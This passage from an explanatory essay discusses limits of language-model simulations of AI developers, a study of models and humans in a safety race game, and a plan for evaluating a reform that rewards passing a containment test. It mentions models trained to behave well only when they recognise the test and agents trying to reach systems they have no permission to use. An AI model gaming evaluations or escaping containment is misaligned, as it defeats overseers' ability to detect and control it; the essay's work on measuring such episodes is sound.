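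This may be weak evidence about developers' behaviour, because most of the measured effect of secrecy came from the scoring. In the version with simple rules, reweighting the same abilities accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the change in the gap. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, any change in what developers built was too small to distinguish from zero. Developers' earlier investments did matter, because they determined which abilities were strong when the weights shifted.

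The results also depend on the researchers' choices. With a different starting set of benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the simple-rules version. When Dave and colleagues counted only the customers who cared most about safety, the gaps for four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse. They ran several sensible checks, and the gaps for 12 benchmarks changed in the same direction in both versions. But they had no real market to compare the simulation with, and they say it doesn't predict one. The simulation is useful for finding side effects to look for in real data.

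It is also unclear whether language models are good stand-ins for the people who run AI companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models playing a simple development race with people who had played the same game. In each round, a player chooses to develop safely, which adds 1 unit of progress, or unsafely, which adds 1.5 units and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, and the risk of that loss rises with the share of rounds they played unsafely. For example, if the maximum risk is 60 percent and the winner played unsafely in six of nine rounds, the risk is 40 percent.

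| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its pattern of play was very different. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of play into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and about half of those from GPT-5.4-nano fitted none. A simulation in which one language model plays every developer could therefore miss the reckless or cautious companies that a reform's effect might depend on.

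They also checked whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, and Dave and colleagues used much stronger ones. Still, a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that a model understands the incentives it is supposed to be responding to. The human comparison is also limited, because volunteers in a short game may not behave like executives with billions of dollars at stake.

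Before using such a simulation to choose a policy, researchers could test whether it reproduces the known effect of a past reform. They could try Gujarat's audits or Nvidia's response to export limits. Both may appear in the model's training data, so researchers would have to disguise the details. A simulation that failed this test would be a poor basis for forecasting what AI developers will do.

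### A plan for one reform

Suppose a state lets each of eight developers skip a 60-day review before releasing a model if the model passes a published containment test. The state wants to reduce real escapes by AI agents, but a developer could pass by training its models to behave well whenever they recognise the test.

To get a baseline, the state orders all eight developers to start keeping their logs a year before it announces the reward. It then picks four at random to enter the scheme first, and the other four enter a year later. The second four serve as a comparison group during that year, but this leaves half the industry outside the scheme until it ends.

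The state judges the reform's success by counting episodes in ordinary training and testing in which agents reach, or try to reach, a system they have no permission to use. It doesn't use the containment test for this because it rewards results on that test. An attack by 700 agents working together counts as one episode, so that one incident can't dominate the count.

Each year, an outside team paid by the state searches a random sample of logs from each group, using the same sample size for every group. Developers don't know in advance which logs it will choose. So that the team can measure its own detection rate, different people plant 400 realistic fake episodes in copies of the logs before each search. The searchers don't know which episodes are fake.

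The state announces in advance that it will count the reform as a failure unless episodes fall by at least 20 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. If a developer withholds logs, the state counts that company's result as a failure, because otherwise a developer with bad results would gain by withholding logs.

Suppose that in the baseline year the team finds 600 real episodes in the first group's logs and 300 of the 400 fakes. Its detection rate is 75 percent, so the logs contained about 800 real episodes. A year later it finds 540 real episodes and 360 of the 400 fakes. Its detection rate is now 90 percent, so the corrected total is about 600. The raw count has fallen by 10 percent, but the corrected total has fallen by 25 percent.

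In the second group, which had no reward, the corrected total also falls, from 800 to 680, or 15 percent, perhaps because every developer tightened its security after a scandal. The first group's total falls by only 10 percentage points more, so the reform has failed by the state's own standard, even if all four developers in that group passed the containment test.
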